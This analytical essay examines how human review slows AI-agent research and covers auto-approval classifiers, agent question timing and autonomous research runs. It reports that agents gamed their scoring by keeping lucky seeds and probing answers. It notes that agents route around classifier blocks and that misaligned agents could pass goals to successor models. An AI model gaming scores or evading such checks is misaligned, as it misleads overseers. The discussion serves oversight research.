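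Among scientists more generally, checking takes time but seems to leave most of AI's benefit intact. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, for Scientific American, that 46% of the scientists whom AI saves time spend over a quarter of the saved hours checking its output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, puts the reported saving at about seven hours a week. If that is the saving before checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of it on checks keeps more than five hours, though some of the 46% will keep much less.

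The survey also found that 44% of the scientists thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the survey as evidence of the shift they saw in their own work. But their bottleneck was reading, while the later stages in the survey include physical experiments and data collection, which nearly a quarter of respondents named as constraints. A backlog of hypotheses may therefore come from slow experiments, such as waiting for cells to grow, rather than slow reading.

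A backlog of ideas is also less harmful than a backlog of finished work. In the queue model, every item needs a check, but a scientist can drop a weak hypothesis without testing it. If she can quickly tell which ideas are promising, a long list does little harm and may improve her next experiment. But if ranking the ideas takes as much thought as testing them, they form another queue. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, told Gamble that AI could help with the ranking, but that the hard part is deciding what to favour, such as an easy test of a small idea or an expensive test of a big one.

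The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Two of the three organisations behind it also belong to a company that sells AI. Both problems could make AI look more useful than it is, but neither obviously biases the answers about checking.

### Software teams and scientists as stand-ins for AI companies

AI companies write a lot of code, so their reviewers probably face some of the same pressure. Anthropic once reported a 67% rise in pull requests per engineer per day, according to O'Reilly. Its later study of its staff found a fivefold rise in code changes per engineer, much larger than the twofold rise in work per reviewer that He and colleagues measured. Unless Anthropic's reviewers had a lot of spare time, its staff must now wait longer for reviews, check a smaller share of the code, or check it less closely.

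However, much research code needs less review than commercial software. A researcher may run a script once and throw it away, so it does no lasting harm if the script is hard to maintain. Review delays at software companies are therefore probably longer than those for code in small experiments. They are a better guide to delays for shared code that trains large models, where one mistake can waste weeks of computing.

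The same delay can also slow research more than it slows software development. A pull request that waits ten days usually holds up one feature while the team works on others, but a ten-day wait on a research project's critical path holds up the whole project. Software studies that count total output don't measure this difference, because they don't track individual ideas from start to finish.

The surveyed scientists whose work depends on laboratories are a poorer comparison for AI researchers, who run most of their experiments on chips and can often score the results automatically. This puts AI researchers closer to programmers and mathematicians. Gamble reports Codreanu's view that computational fields can test an idea from start to finish on a computer, although they still need computing power and good data. Slow experiment setup is therefore less likely to cause a backlog at an AI company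 than in a biology department, while a shortage of chips or of people to interpret the results is more likely to cause one.

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and He and colleagues' data end in April, and agents have improved since. If better agents make fewer mistakes, each check takes less time, and a small improvement can shorten a long queue a lot. If the reviewer who receives 5.9 results an hour can check 6.6 an hour instead of 6, the mean time a result spends waiting and being checked falls from ten hours to about 86 minutes. But better agents also encourage people to run more of them, and if arrivals also rise by 10%, to 6.49 an hour, the mean is still about nine hours.

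## How can developers shorten the wait while people still decide?

A reviewer's queue gets shorter if agents make fewer mistakes, but companies can also change how people and agents hand work to each other. A person who receives a request has to notice it, become free to deal with it, read it and decide, and each step adds to the wait. In the thirty-hour loop, the manager's approval took 6 hours and 10 minutes, and six of those hours passed before he had noticed the request and was free to deal with it. A clearer request might have saved five minutes, while a system that didn't need to ask him would have avoided the wait entirely.

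### Fewer requests for permission

Until recently, coding agents needed user approval for most commands that could change something, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Users can approve some kinds of action in advance, but no list covers every command an agent might write. AI companies have therefore added automatic approval, in which a second model reviews the remaining actions in place of the user.

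Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sorts actions. Claude can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the project without asking, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Everything else goes to a classifier model. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Companies can tell the classifier which code repositories, storage and websites they trust, so that routine work there goes ahead.

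When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way, though it may also ask the person for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and after those mistakes Claude usually retried instead of waiting for a person.

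OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system only replaces the human reviewer with an agent, and the limits on files and network access stay the same. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found another way forward in four of those seven cases, so only three requests reached a person.

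Automatic approval removes all four parts of the delay for routine requests, though each check uses a little extra computing. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than when users approved actions by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although people who write a lot of code may also be quicker to switch it on.

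Anthropic's earlier study classified completed turns, so it probably left out most of the prompts that appeared mid-turn. This could explain why the ninefold gain looks too large beside the study's finding that missing access and approvals caused only 23% of Claude's stops.

The largest gains come when nobody is at work. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 22:00, it ran until 5:00, and he had three pull requests by morning. With manual approval, it might have stopped at the first permission request and waited for him all night.

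Automatic approval helps much less when the agent needs a real decision. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Teams also leave some approvals to people. The Nuro engineer checks reviews of colleagues' code before Claude sends them, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each step himself when Claude works on live infrastructure.

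### Fuller instructions at the start

An agent has fewer reasons to stop when the user's request is clear. Danjou recommends that agents ask one specific question before they start instead of five vague ones afterwards. Someone who has just assigned a task is usually still at their desk, so they notice the question at once and remember the context, while the same question at 21:00 would wait until morning.

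Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing matters by removing a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and giving it to the agent at different points in the work. The table shows their results on one set of office-style tasks that agents complete with software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

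| When the agent received the missing information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal bases all its work on that goal, while an agent that lacks a data source can often find one by exploring. In a set of coding tasks tested by Gulati and colleagues, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. This result conflicts with their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of their figures rest on as few as five combinations of task and model.

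When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask questions, the agents rarely asked at a good time. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents on desktop software, found the same problem in GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6. Both did worst on the tasks that called for a question, mostly because they committed to a first guess.

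Developers can make agents ask their questions before they build anything. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of agents that build software for a client, the agent can inspect the materials and question the client, but it can't write the software until it has finished asking. To avoid bothering people with trivial questions, *CONTRA* (2026) generates programs under different possible answers and compares how they behave. If the programs behave the same way whichever answer is right, the question is unnecessary.

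Writing fuller instructions and reviewing a plan take up the person's time at the start, when she may not yet know what she wants. Still, rejecting a plan that takes ten minutes to read wastes much less time than rejecting a night's work. Fuller instructions stop being useful in exploratory research, where the right answer to one question depends on an earlier result.

### Questions that don't stop the work

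An agent can also keep working after it sends a question. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, separates urgent questions, for which the agent waits, from others, for which the agent saves its state, suspends itself and resumes when the reply arrives. Suspending the agent frees the computer, but the project moves faster only if the agent has useful work to do before the reply arrives.

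While an agent waits for a person's answer, it can do work that doesn't depend on that answer. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different machines, an agent waiting for someone to confirm an action can look up past records but can't take the action itself. If all the remaining work depends on the answer, the agent can save a copy of its work, proceed on its best guess, and list the assumption at the top of its report. The person then confirms or corrects the assumption when reviewing the result.

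Gulati and colleagues' table suggests that questions about data sources can wait overnight better than questions about goals. An agent that starts a twenty-hour job at 17:00 has done 80% of it by 9:00. By then it may have found the right data source even if it first guessed wrong, but correcting a wrong goal barely helps. The agents in the study had to continue from where they were. An agent with an earlier saved copy could go back to it and recover, but would have to repeat the night's work.

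Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one fact. It can search old records, ask a person, or do other work, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Suppose the agent has one hour of other work, a search also takes an hour and has an even chance of success, and the person is available in half of all hours. An agent that searches first and asks only if the search fails takes 2.5 hours on average. An agent that asks at once, then does the other work if the person is available and searches if she isn't, takes 1.75 hours.

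The faster agent also uses more of the person's time. She answers a question from it in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for the agent that searches first. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could make its projects slower. But encouraging more questions could also be a mistake, since a person who supervises twenty agents may not have time to answer them. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent knows its chance of finding the fact, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

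### AI review before human review

An AI reviewer can check finished work before a person does. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in each pull request, test their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A person still gives the final approval. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Before Anthropic used the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and now 54% do.

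An automatic review gives a programmer comments in 20 minutes, instead of whenever a colleague is free. The programmer can fix the obvious faults before anyone else reads the code, which leaves the colleague less to find. Anthropic studied past failures of its claude.ai service and estimated that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release.

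That result is useful because those bugs got past some very good engineers, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. It also covers only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past the AI. A team that wants to avoid such failures can't skip its own review because the AI found nothing. Anthropic hasn't reported how much reading time the system saves.

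Comments also take time to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh this for OpenAI's reviewer with a formula:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. On average, a comment that is right 80% of the time saves 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes, while one that is right 10% of the time loses 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9 = −8). OpenAI therefore tuned its AI code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, so they still spent time reading the nearly half that led to no change.

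In the queue model, having AI review results first helps most when the human reviewer is already close to overloaded. For the reviewer who spends ten minutes on each check and receives five results an hour, each result takes an hour on average, including time in the queue. If AI review cut her checks to eight minutes, the average would fall to 24 minutes, or 44 with 20 minutes added for the AI review. But if she received only three results an hour, the average would fall from 20 minutes to 13, and the 20 minutes of AI review would make the total longer.

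### Results that are quicker to trust

A person can sometimes check a test result instead of the work itself. Nuro's agents run overnight and try to improve the scores that the company uses to evaluate its driving software. The agents can tell from the scores whether a change helped, without asking anyone, and an engineer can start with those scores in the morning. She then spends less time reading and deciding, and if the team has agreed on a threshold score, the next experiment can start without her.

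Automated checking goes furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, as one did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof well before independent mathematicians had finished reading it. Someone still has to write the test or formal statement and judge whether it matches what the company wants. Writing it can take longer than reading one result, and saves time only over many. A change that raises a small model's score may not help a large one, and no test written for the small model would reveal that.

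Where no test exists, a good summary can at least shorten the reading. Danjou wants each agent to report what changed and why, in a form he can judge in ten seconds. At a reading speed of 238 words a minute, that allows about 40 words, which is enough to approve a routine change or to see that a result deserves a closer look, but not to find a flaw in an experiment.

Batching also helps him more than any tool he has installed. He lets several agents finish and reviews their work together, so he switches between tasks less often. The first agent to finish has to wait for the last, so batching works well for independent jobs but poorly for a single chain of decisions.

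Ranking the queue shortens the most harmful waits but lengthens others. If every question takes equally long and only a person can answer it, the person should start with the one whose delay does the most harm. The best order can change when agents can search for their own answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one agent has an urgent question and a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while another has a question a quarter as urgent and a 10% chance. If those are the only two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can answer, she should start with the second agent's question, because the first agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free to help the third.

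Ignoring this would raise the total cost in the example by only 4%. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that coordinates searching, asking and ranking cut the combined cost of delay, computing and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with common rules for when to ask. Ranking alone probably accounts for a small part of that reduction. When a person's queue grows faster than she reads, ranking can help only by determining which questions she never reaches.

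### Someone on duty

If requests arrive at random and the only person who can answer works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, the mean wait is 15.2 hours. A company could staff three shifts on weekdays or use offices in three time zones, which would leave only the 48-hour weekend uncovered. The formula for off-hours waits then gives a mean of 48² / (2 × 168) = 6.9 hours.

Staffing three shifts a day from Monday to Friday takes 120 hours a week instead of 40. Covering 9:00 to 17:00 on all seven days takes only 56 hours and, if requests arrive at random, reduces the mean wait even more, to 5.3 hours, because the weekend causes most of the waiting.

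A research loop doesn't produce requests at random times, which can reverse the ranking. In the loop where agents and experiments need 13.2 hours between decisions, a researcher on weekday hours gets five turns a week. Seven-day cover gives seven, because each result arrives late in the evening and waits until morning. Round-the-clock cover on weekdays gives ten. The right pattern depends on when the work tends to stop, which a company could check in its own logs.

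Working in shifts means that agents' questions are noticed and answered sooner, and it avoids the poor judgement of someone who gets up at night to answer them. But the night colleague needs to know the project. If each person takes half an hour to catch up at the start of a shift, three shifts spend an hour and a half a day on it. That is acceptable when the question is whether to release some chips. When the question is why a training method failed, the colleague may reasonably leave it for the researcher who has been thinking about it for a month, and then the wait is as long as before.

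### Accepting less work

The remaining method is to let less into the queue. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that when one stage of a process becomes much faster than the next, people have to restrict the input. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote. Many requests in such a queue go out of date before anyone reads them, and by then their authors may no longer care. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust and sometimes stops accepting pull requests for a while.

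In the queue model, a reviewer who is almost always busy can cut the delay from ten hours to one hour by turning away 15% of the work. A company can get a similar effect by having each agent wait until someone has checked its last task before it starts a new one.

The limit reduces only the waiting, and the rejected work is lost. In commercial software, most of that work may not matter much. In research, the rejected result could be the important one, and a rule based on who sent it does little to identify which result matters. A company could ask agents to submit only their best results, but choosing the best takes some of the research taste that agents still lack.

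Ronacher thinks that a person responsible for a result has to understand it, and that he was the bottleneck in his own work long before AI agents arrived. He can imagine responsibility moving from individuals to the whole organisation, as it did from weavers to textile factories, but he doesn't see how that would happen.

### One project, three methods

Suppose a project needs 48 hours of work by agents and chips, done in sequence, starting at 9:00 on Monday. The agent asks for permission every two hours and for a choice between approaches every twelve hours. One researcher answers immediately, but only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

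With no changes, the agent does eight hours of work each day before a permission request stops it for the night. It finishes at 17:00 the following Monday, and the researcher starts reading the result on Tuesday.

| Method | When the researcher can start reading | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second Tuesday, 9:00 | 8 |
| Asynchronous questions | Second Tuesday, 9:00 | 8 |
| Automatic approval | Friday, 9:00 | 4 |
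| Automatic approval and asynchronous questions | Wednesday, 9:00 | 2 |
| Three weekday shifts | Wednesday, 9:00 | 2 |

Three-shift cover saves the most time of any single method, but it requires two more people who understand the project. Automatic approval saves four days without extra people. Asynchronous questions save no time on their own, because the agent still stops at 17:00 for permission. Combined with automatic approval, they save as much time as shift cover, provided the agent's overnight assumptions are right. The agent makes one assumption on Monday night and one on Tuesday night, and a single wrong one delays the result by a day.

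The ranking of these methods depends on how often the agent stops for each reason. If the agent needed no permissions, automatic approval would save nothing and asynchronous questions would save two days. A method may still be useful even if a company tries it and sees no improvement, because another kind of stop may be holding up the agent at the same time.

None of the three methods shortens the time the researcher needs to understand the result. If that takes a full working day, it is 4% of the slowest schedule and 14% of the fastest. If she runs five projects side by side on the fastest schedule, she receives all five results on Wednesday morning. At one result a day, she finishes at 17:00 on the second Tuesday, the same time she would have finished judging a single project without any of the three methods.

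## How good is the research when no person steers it?

Automatic approval and asynchronous questions shorten the wait for a person, who still directs the work as it goes on. A company could instead let agents run a whole project alone and show a person only the finished result. This removes every wait along the way, but it saves time only if the result is good enough to use. Several groups tried this in 2026, with very different outcomes.

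### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a program in which an agent improves the code that trains a small language model. In each loop, according to VentureBeat, the agent makes a change, such as a different learning rate, and trains the model for five minutes. It then measures the model's error on text outside the training data, keeps the change if the error fell, and otherwise reverses it. One overnight run completed 126 experiments and cut the error by about 3%.

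Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. The result on the larger model matters because an agent that tries 700 changes against one score will find some that help only by luck, and those would probably not have worked on another model.

Only one experiment in 35 led to an improvement, but each failure took about five minutes on one chip, and nobody had to read about the failures. If Karpathy had judged every result himself, taking two minutes each time and working from 9:00 to 17:00, the loop would have completed about 69 experiments a day, and 700 would have taken just over two working weeks.

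In Karpathy's (2026) setup, the person no longer edits the training code. Before the agent starts, they write a text file that tells it how to do research. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found improvements in one night that Karpathy had missed in months of tuning by hand. His advice to researchers is to "remove yourself as the bottleneck", but only where an objective measure exists. He expects agents to do worse at anything "softer".

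Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better model designs that large companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. Both sides can be right, since companies had already automated some design decisions and agents let a search try a wider range of changes.

Karpathy's training code had only 630 lines, and he accepts that a leading company's code is far more complex. Two industrial projects suggest what happens at a larger scale. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), a similar system worked on 100 training pipelines and improved the main measure on fresh test data in 28 of them. Experts can steer that system or leave it alone, so people may have guided some of the 28 improvements. When no change helped during the search, the system kept the existing version,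 so a failed search wasted only computing time.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a lower ceiling. A single agent that could change only settings did slightly worse than a version people had tuned by hand. An agent that could also rewrite the code beat that version by 10%, then stopped improving no matter how many more experiments it ran. The agent never questioned its measure of success, and it kept design choices from early runs in all the later ones. The project's best result came after a person decided to give the model data on behaviour as well as content.

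### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's researchers gave agents a more open problem with a single score. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model train a stronger one, which they call weak-to-strong supervision. They measure how close the strong model comes to its performance when it trains on correct answers:

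performance gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%. (The percentages are invented.)

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

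People chose the problem, built the scoring method and gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving the agents a detailed workflow also made the results worse. The most useful human advice was therefore short, and no agent had to wait for it because it came before they started.

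The 0.97 probably overstates the achievement, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Some changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

On new data, which gave a fairer test, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and they tried only one idea.

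Methods from later work transferred better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and privacy violations. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the early version's gap to a perfect safety score, while the released version closed 72%. Anthropic has not tested whether the gains would last through further training.

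In this project, a monitoring agent read each proposed method before it ran, so even this check did not require waiting for a person. The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours to propose methods. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so the comparison mostly shows the value of repeated attempts.

### Agents that chose their own question

Karpathy and Anthropic both chose the problem for their agents. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let the agent choose it. The instructions suggested only societal problems that the agent could study with open data. In each of five runs, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, chose one within 33 to 72 minutes, did the analysis on a laptop and finished a draft paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. Nobody gave it research advice, and it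 never asked for permission.

Other AI models took the place of colleagues. One criticised the agent's five best questions, for about $2 per run, and another re-ran the analysis and reviewed the draft. The agent still had to wait whenever it reached its subscription's usage limits. These waits took up to 6.3 hours in a single run and, across all five runs, 22% of the time to a first draft.

Only AI systems have judged the papers so far. Two other models gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They considered most of the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, a smaller event that accepts about 70% of submissions, but mostly rejected them for a leading conference. They rated correctness much higher than novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. In every run, the agent changed its methods in response to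 criticism it received after choosing its candidates, but it never changed its choice of question.

Fujimura's influence on the research was also larger than it appears. The final instructions took 13 development runs, and small changes to them coincided with large changes in topic. When the instructions named computer science, the agents studied subjects such as caches and document search. After Fujimura replaced this with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about society. In the final five runs, four papers used the same kind of satellite data. The agents in the weak-to-strong project also converged when they had no assigned directions.

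Fujimura reported all five runs instead of only the best, which makes the results more credible. However, one was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three later results. None of the questions was about AI, so the study is weak evidence about how well agents would choose topics for an AI company.

### Six days on someone else's question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data a model receives has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded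 the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty chip servers without help, so the engineering was not the problem. The research team stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

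The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small tests, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but stopped after five. The other agent took less than fourteen hours to rule out six approaches to building a detector. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

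Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and showed most of the same faults. The recurring faults make it less likely that the original software caused the failure.

Two questions are a small sample, though, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their evidence is still hard to dismiss, because the AI reviewers they gave the agents found many of the same faults. It is weaker evidence about newer models, which the team plans to test.

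### What a score provides

The four projects gave their agents very different feedback.

| Project | Time and cost | Feedback during the work | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 2 days, one chip | A score every five minutes | Instructions, measure | Training 11% faster |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 5 days, $18,000 | A score on request | Problem, measure, starting directions | 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people |
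| Fujimura's five runs | 6.5–11.7 active hours each | A critique and a review by other models | Broad area | Near workshop level, according to AI reviewers |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two runs | 6 days, up to $3,000 plus chips | AI reviews of drafts | Question | Experts rejected both papers |

The clearest difference between the two successful projects and the others is that a program could score each attempt in the successful ones. A better model doesn't explain the successes, since Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision and the newer Opus 4.8 failed to answer either conference question. The weak-to-strong project also had more agents and more money, but agents that leave half their budget unspent would probably not have done much better with a larger one.

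Feedback alone was not enough for the agents in the conference experiment, whose AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents kept adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a researcher might have decided to start again. Unlike a score, which shows at once whether a change helped, a review lists a serious flaw in the data beside a dozen minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

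The standard of success also differed, because autoresearch succeeded if a number improved, while the agents in the conference experiment had to convince experts that they had answered a question. Karpathy's 20 changes might not have made a good conference paper either, but a company that wants faster training doesn't need a paper.

Much therefore depends on what share of AI research has a usable score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the same team, predicts rapid progress on goals such as efficiency but says this is unlikely to lead to explosive progress overall. Anthropic's view that most advances come from repeatedly scaling up and fixing what breaks suggests the opposite. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

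Wen and colleagues give two reasons the boundary could move. Agents that run many cheap experiments may not need good research taste, because they can find by trial what an experienced researcher would have guessed. This argument is strong for five-minute experiments but weak for large training runs, which a company can afford to try only a few times. Wen and colleagues also hope that better weak-to-strong methods could train models to judge work that has no score today. Agents could then get a usable score for a research plan as well as for a finished model.

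### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with researchers' detours on decisions that have no automatic score. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025. With only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

These numbers are of limited use because Anthropic deliberately picked detours, so the models' choices were compared with weak ones. Even then, the newer model did no better in more than a third of cases.

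Combining the 64% with the 20% from moments when the researcher's next move was strong gives a rough idea of how the model would do if it made every decision. If 30% of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the model's step would be better in 0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 20% = 33% of cases. It would be better half the time only if 68% of her decisions were detours. Many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and these percentages don't measure how much better or worse each step was.

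The judge also knew where the researcher's path had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions. A suggestion that looked better than a known detour could have led to another detour. The researcher could not have used the model only when she was about to go wrong, because Anthropic identified those moments in hindsight.

### Time saved now, time spent later

Leaving a person out of a decision saves the time she would have taken to answer. In return, the agent sometimes makes a mistake that she would have prevented, and someone has to find it and redo the work. Leaving her out saves time on average when:

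wait for an answer > chance of a mistake she would have prevented × time lost to it

When one person answers during office hours, requests that arrive at random wait 15.2 hours on average. The table shows how often the agent would have to make such a mistake for asking to be faster, assuming that wait.

| Decision | Time lost to a mistake | Mistakes needed to justify asking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a change after a five-minute run | 5 minutes | Asking never pays |
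| Which direction to take for two days | 48 hours | 32% |
| Which approach to pursue for six days | 144 hours | 11% |

For small changes that are judged by a score, an agent can be wrong 97% of the time and still work much faster without a person. Karpathy's agent was wrong almost that often. The same is true of fixing crashed jobs and repeating experiments, where mistakes show up quickly. Removing the person from these decisions eliminates nearly all of the waiting.

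In a six-day project, waiting for an expert is worthwhile even if the agent would otherwise go wrong in only one case in nine. In the conference experiment, both agents went wrong, giving up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. If they had asked an expert then and waited 15.2 hours for the answer, they would have had about 119 of their 144 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such advice would have rescued the papers. The production project improved after a person changed its direction, which is some evidence that advice can rescue a project.

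When no person steers the work, more of the human effort also comes at the end. Kirgis and colleagues say that an expert needs days to grade a paper in depth, so a company that skips a ten-minute decision on direction may need that long to discover that the result is unusable. But Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them, partly because they already had a score to start from.

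People can make some of these decisions before the agents start, such as choosing the question, assigning different directions and defining success, so that the agents don't have to wait for them. It is harder to decide in advance that an approach has failed, because that depends on the results. For that decision, a company could schedule one human check during the working day, after the first few hours of exploration, and let the agents run alone for the rest of the week.

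The measure of success deserves the most care because, if it is wrong, every later experiment improves the wrong thing while the scores keep rising. Wen and colleagues expect the main human bottleneck in their field to move from proposing ideas to designing such measures. They removed several shortcuts from their own tests before the agents began, but the agents found others.

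## What do human approvals buy for the time they take?

Waiting for a person's approval can be worthwhile even when it slows a project, because some mistakes do harm that redoing the work can't fix. A company can repeat a bad experiment, but it can't take back a model that outsiders have copied. Requiring approval gives someone a chance to stop such a mistake in advance, and its value depends on how often that person would notice a problem.

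### Stopping a mistake before it spreads

In the eighty-hour cycle, agents at 50 times human speed shorten one turn of the loop to 21.2 hours, or to 13.2 if nobody has to wait for a decision. The company can therefore finish 15 turns in two weeks with approvals, or 25 without them. Suppose each turn builds on the last and has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which makes every later turn worthless until someone finds it. If an approver catches every flaw, the company loses only the flawed turns and ends up with 13.5 good ones on average. Without an approver it gets 8.4, because a flaw almost always appears within the two weeks and goes unnoticed.

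If the chance of a flaw is only 2%, the loop produces 19.4 good turns without approvals and 14.7 with them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that approvals can speed up research when agents are unreliable and each result depends on earlier ones.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could help to train or test the next model and pass on its goals. That more capable model would then help to build its own successor. AI companies cannot yet guarantee that their agents are aligned. Requiring a person to approve each new model before it joins the research could break this cycle, but only if that person can recognise a misaligned model. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had misaligned on purpose.

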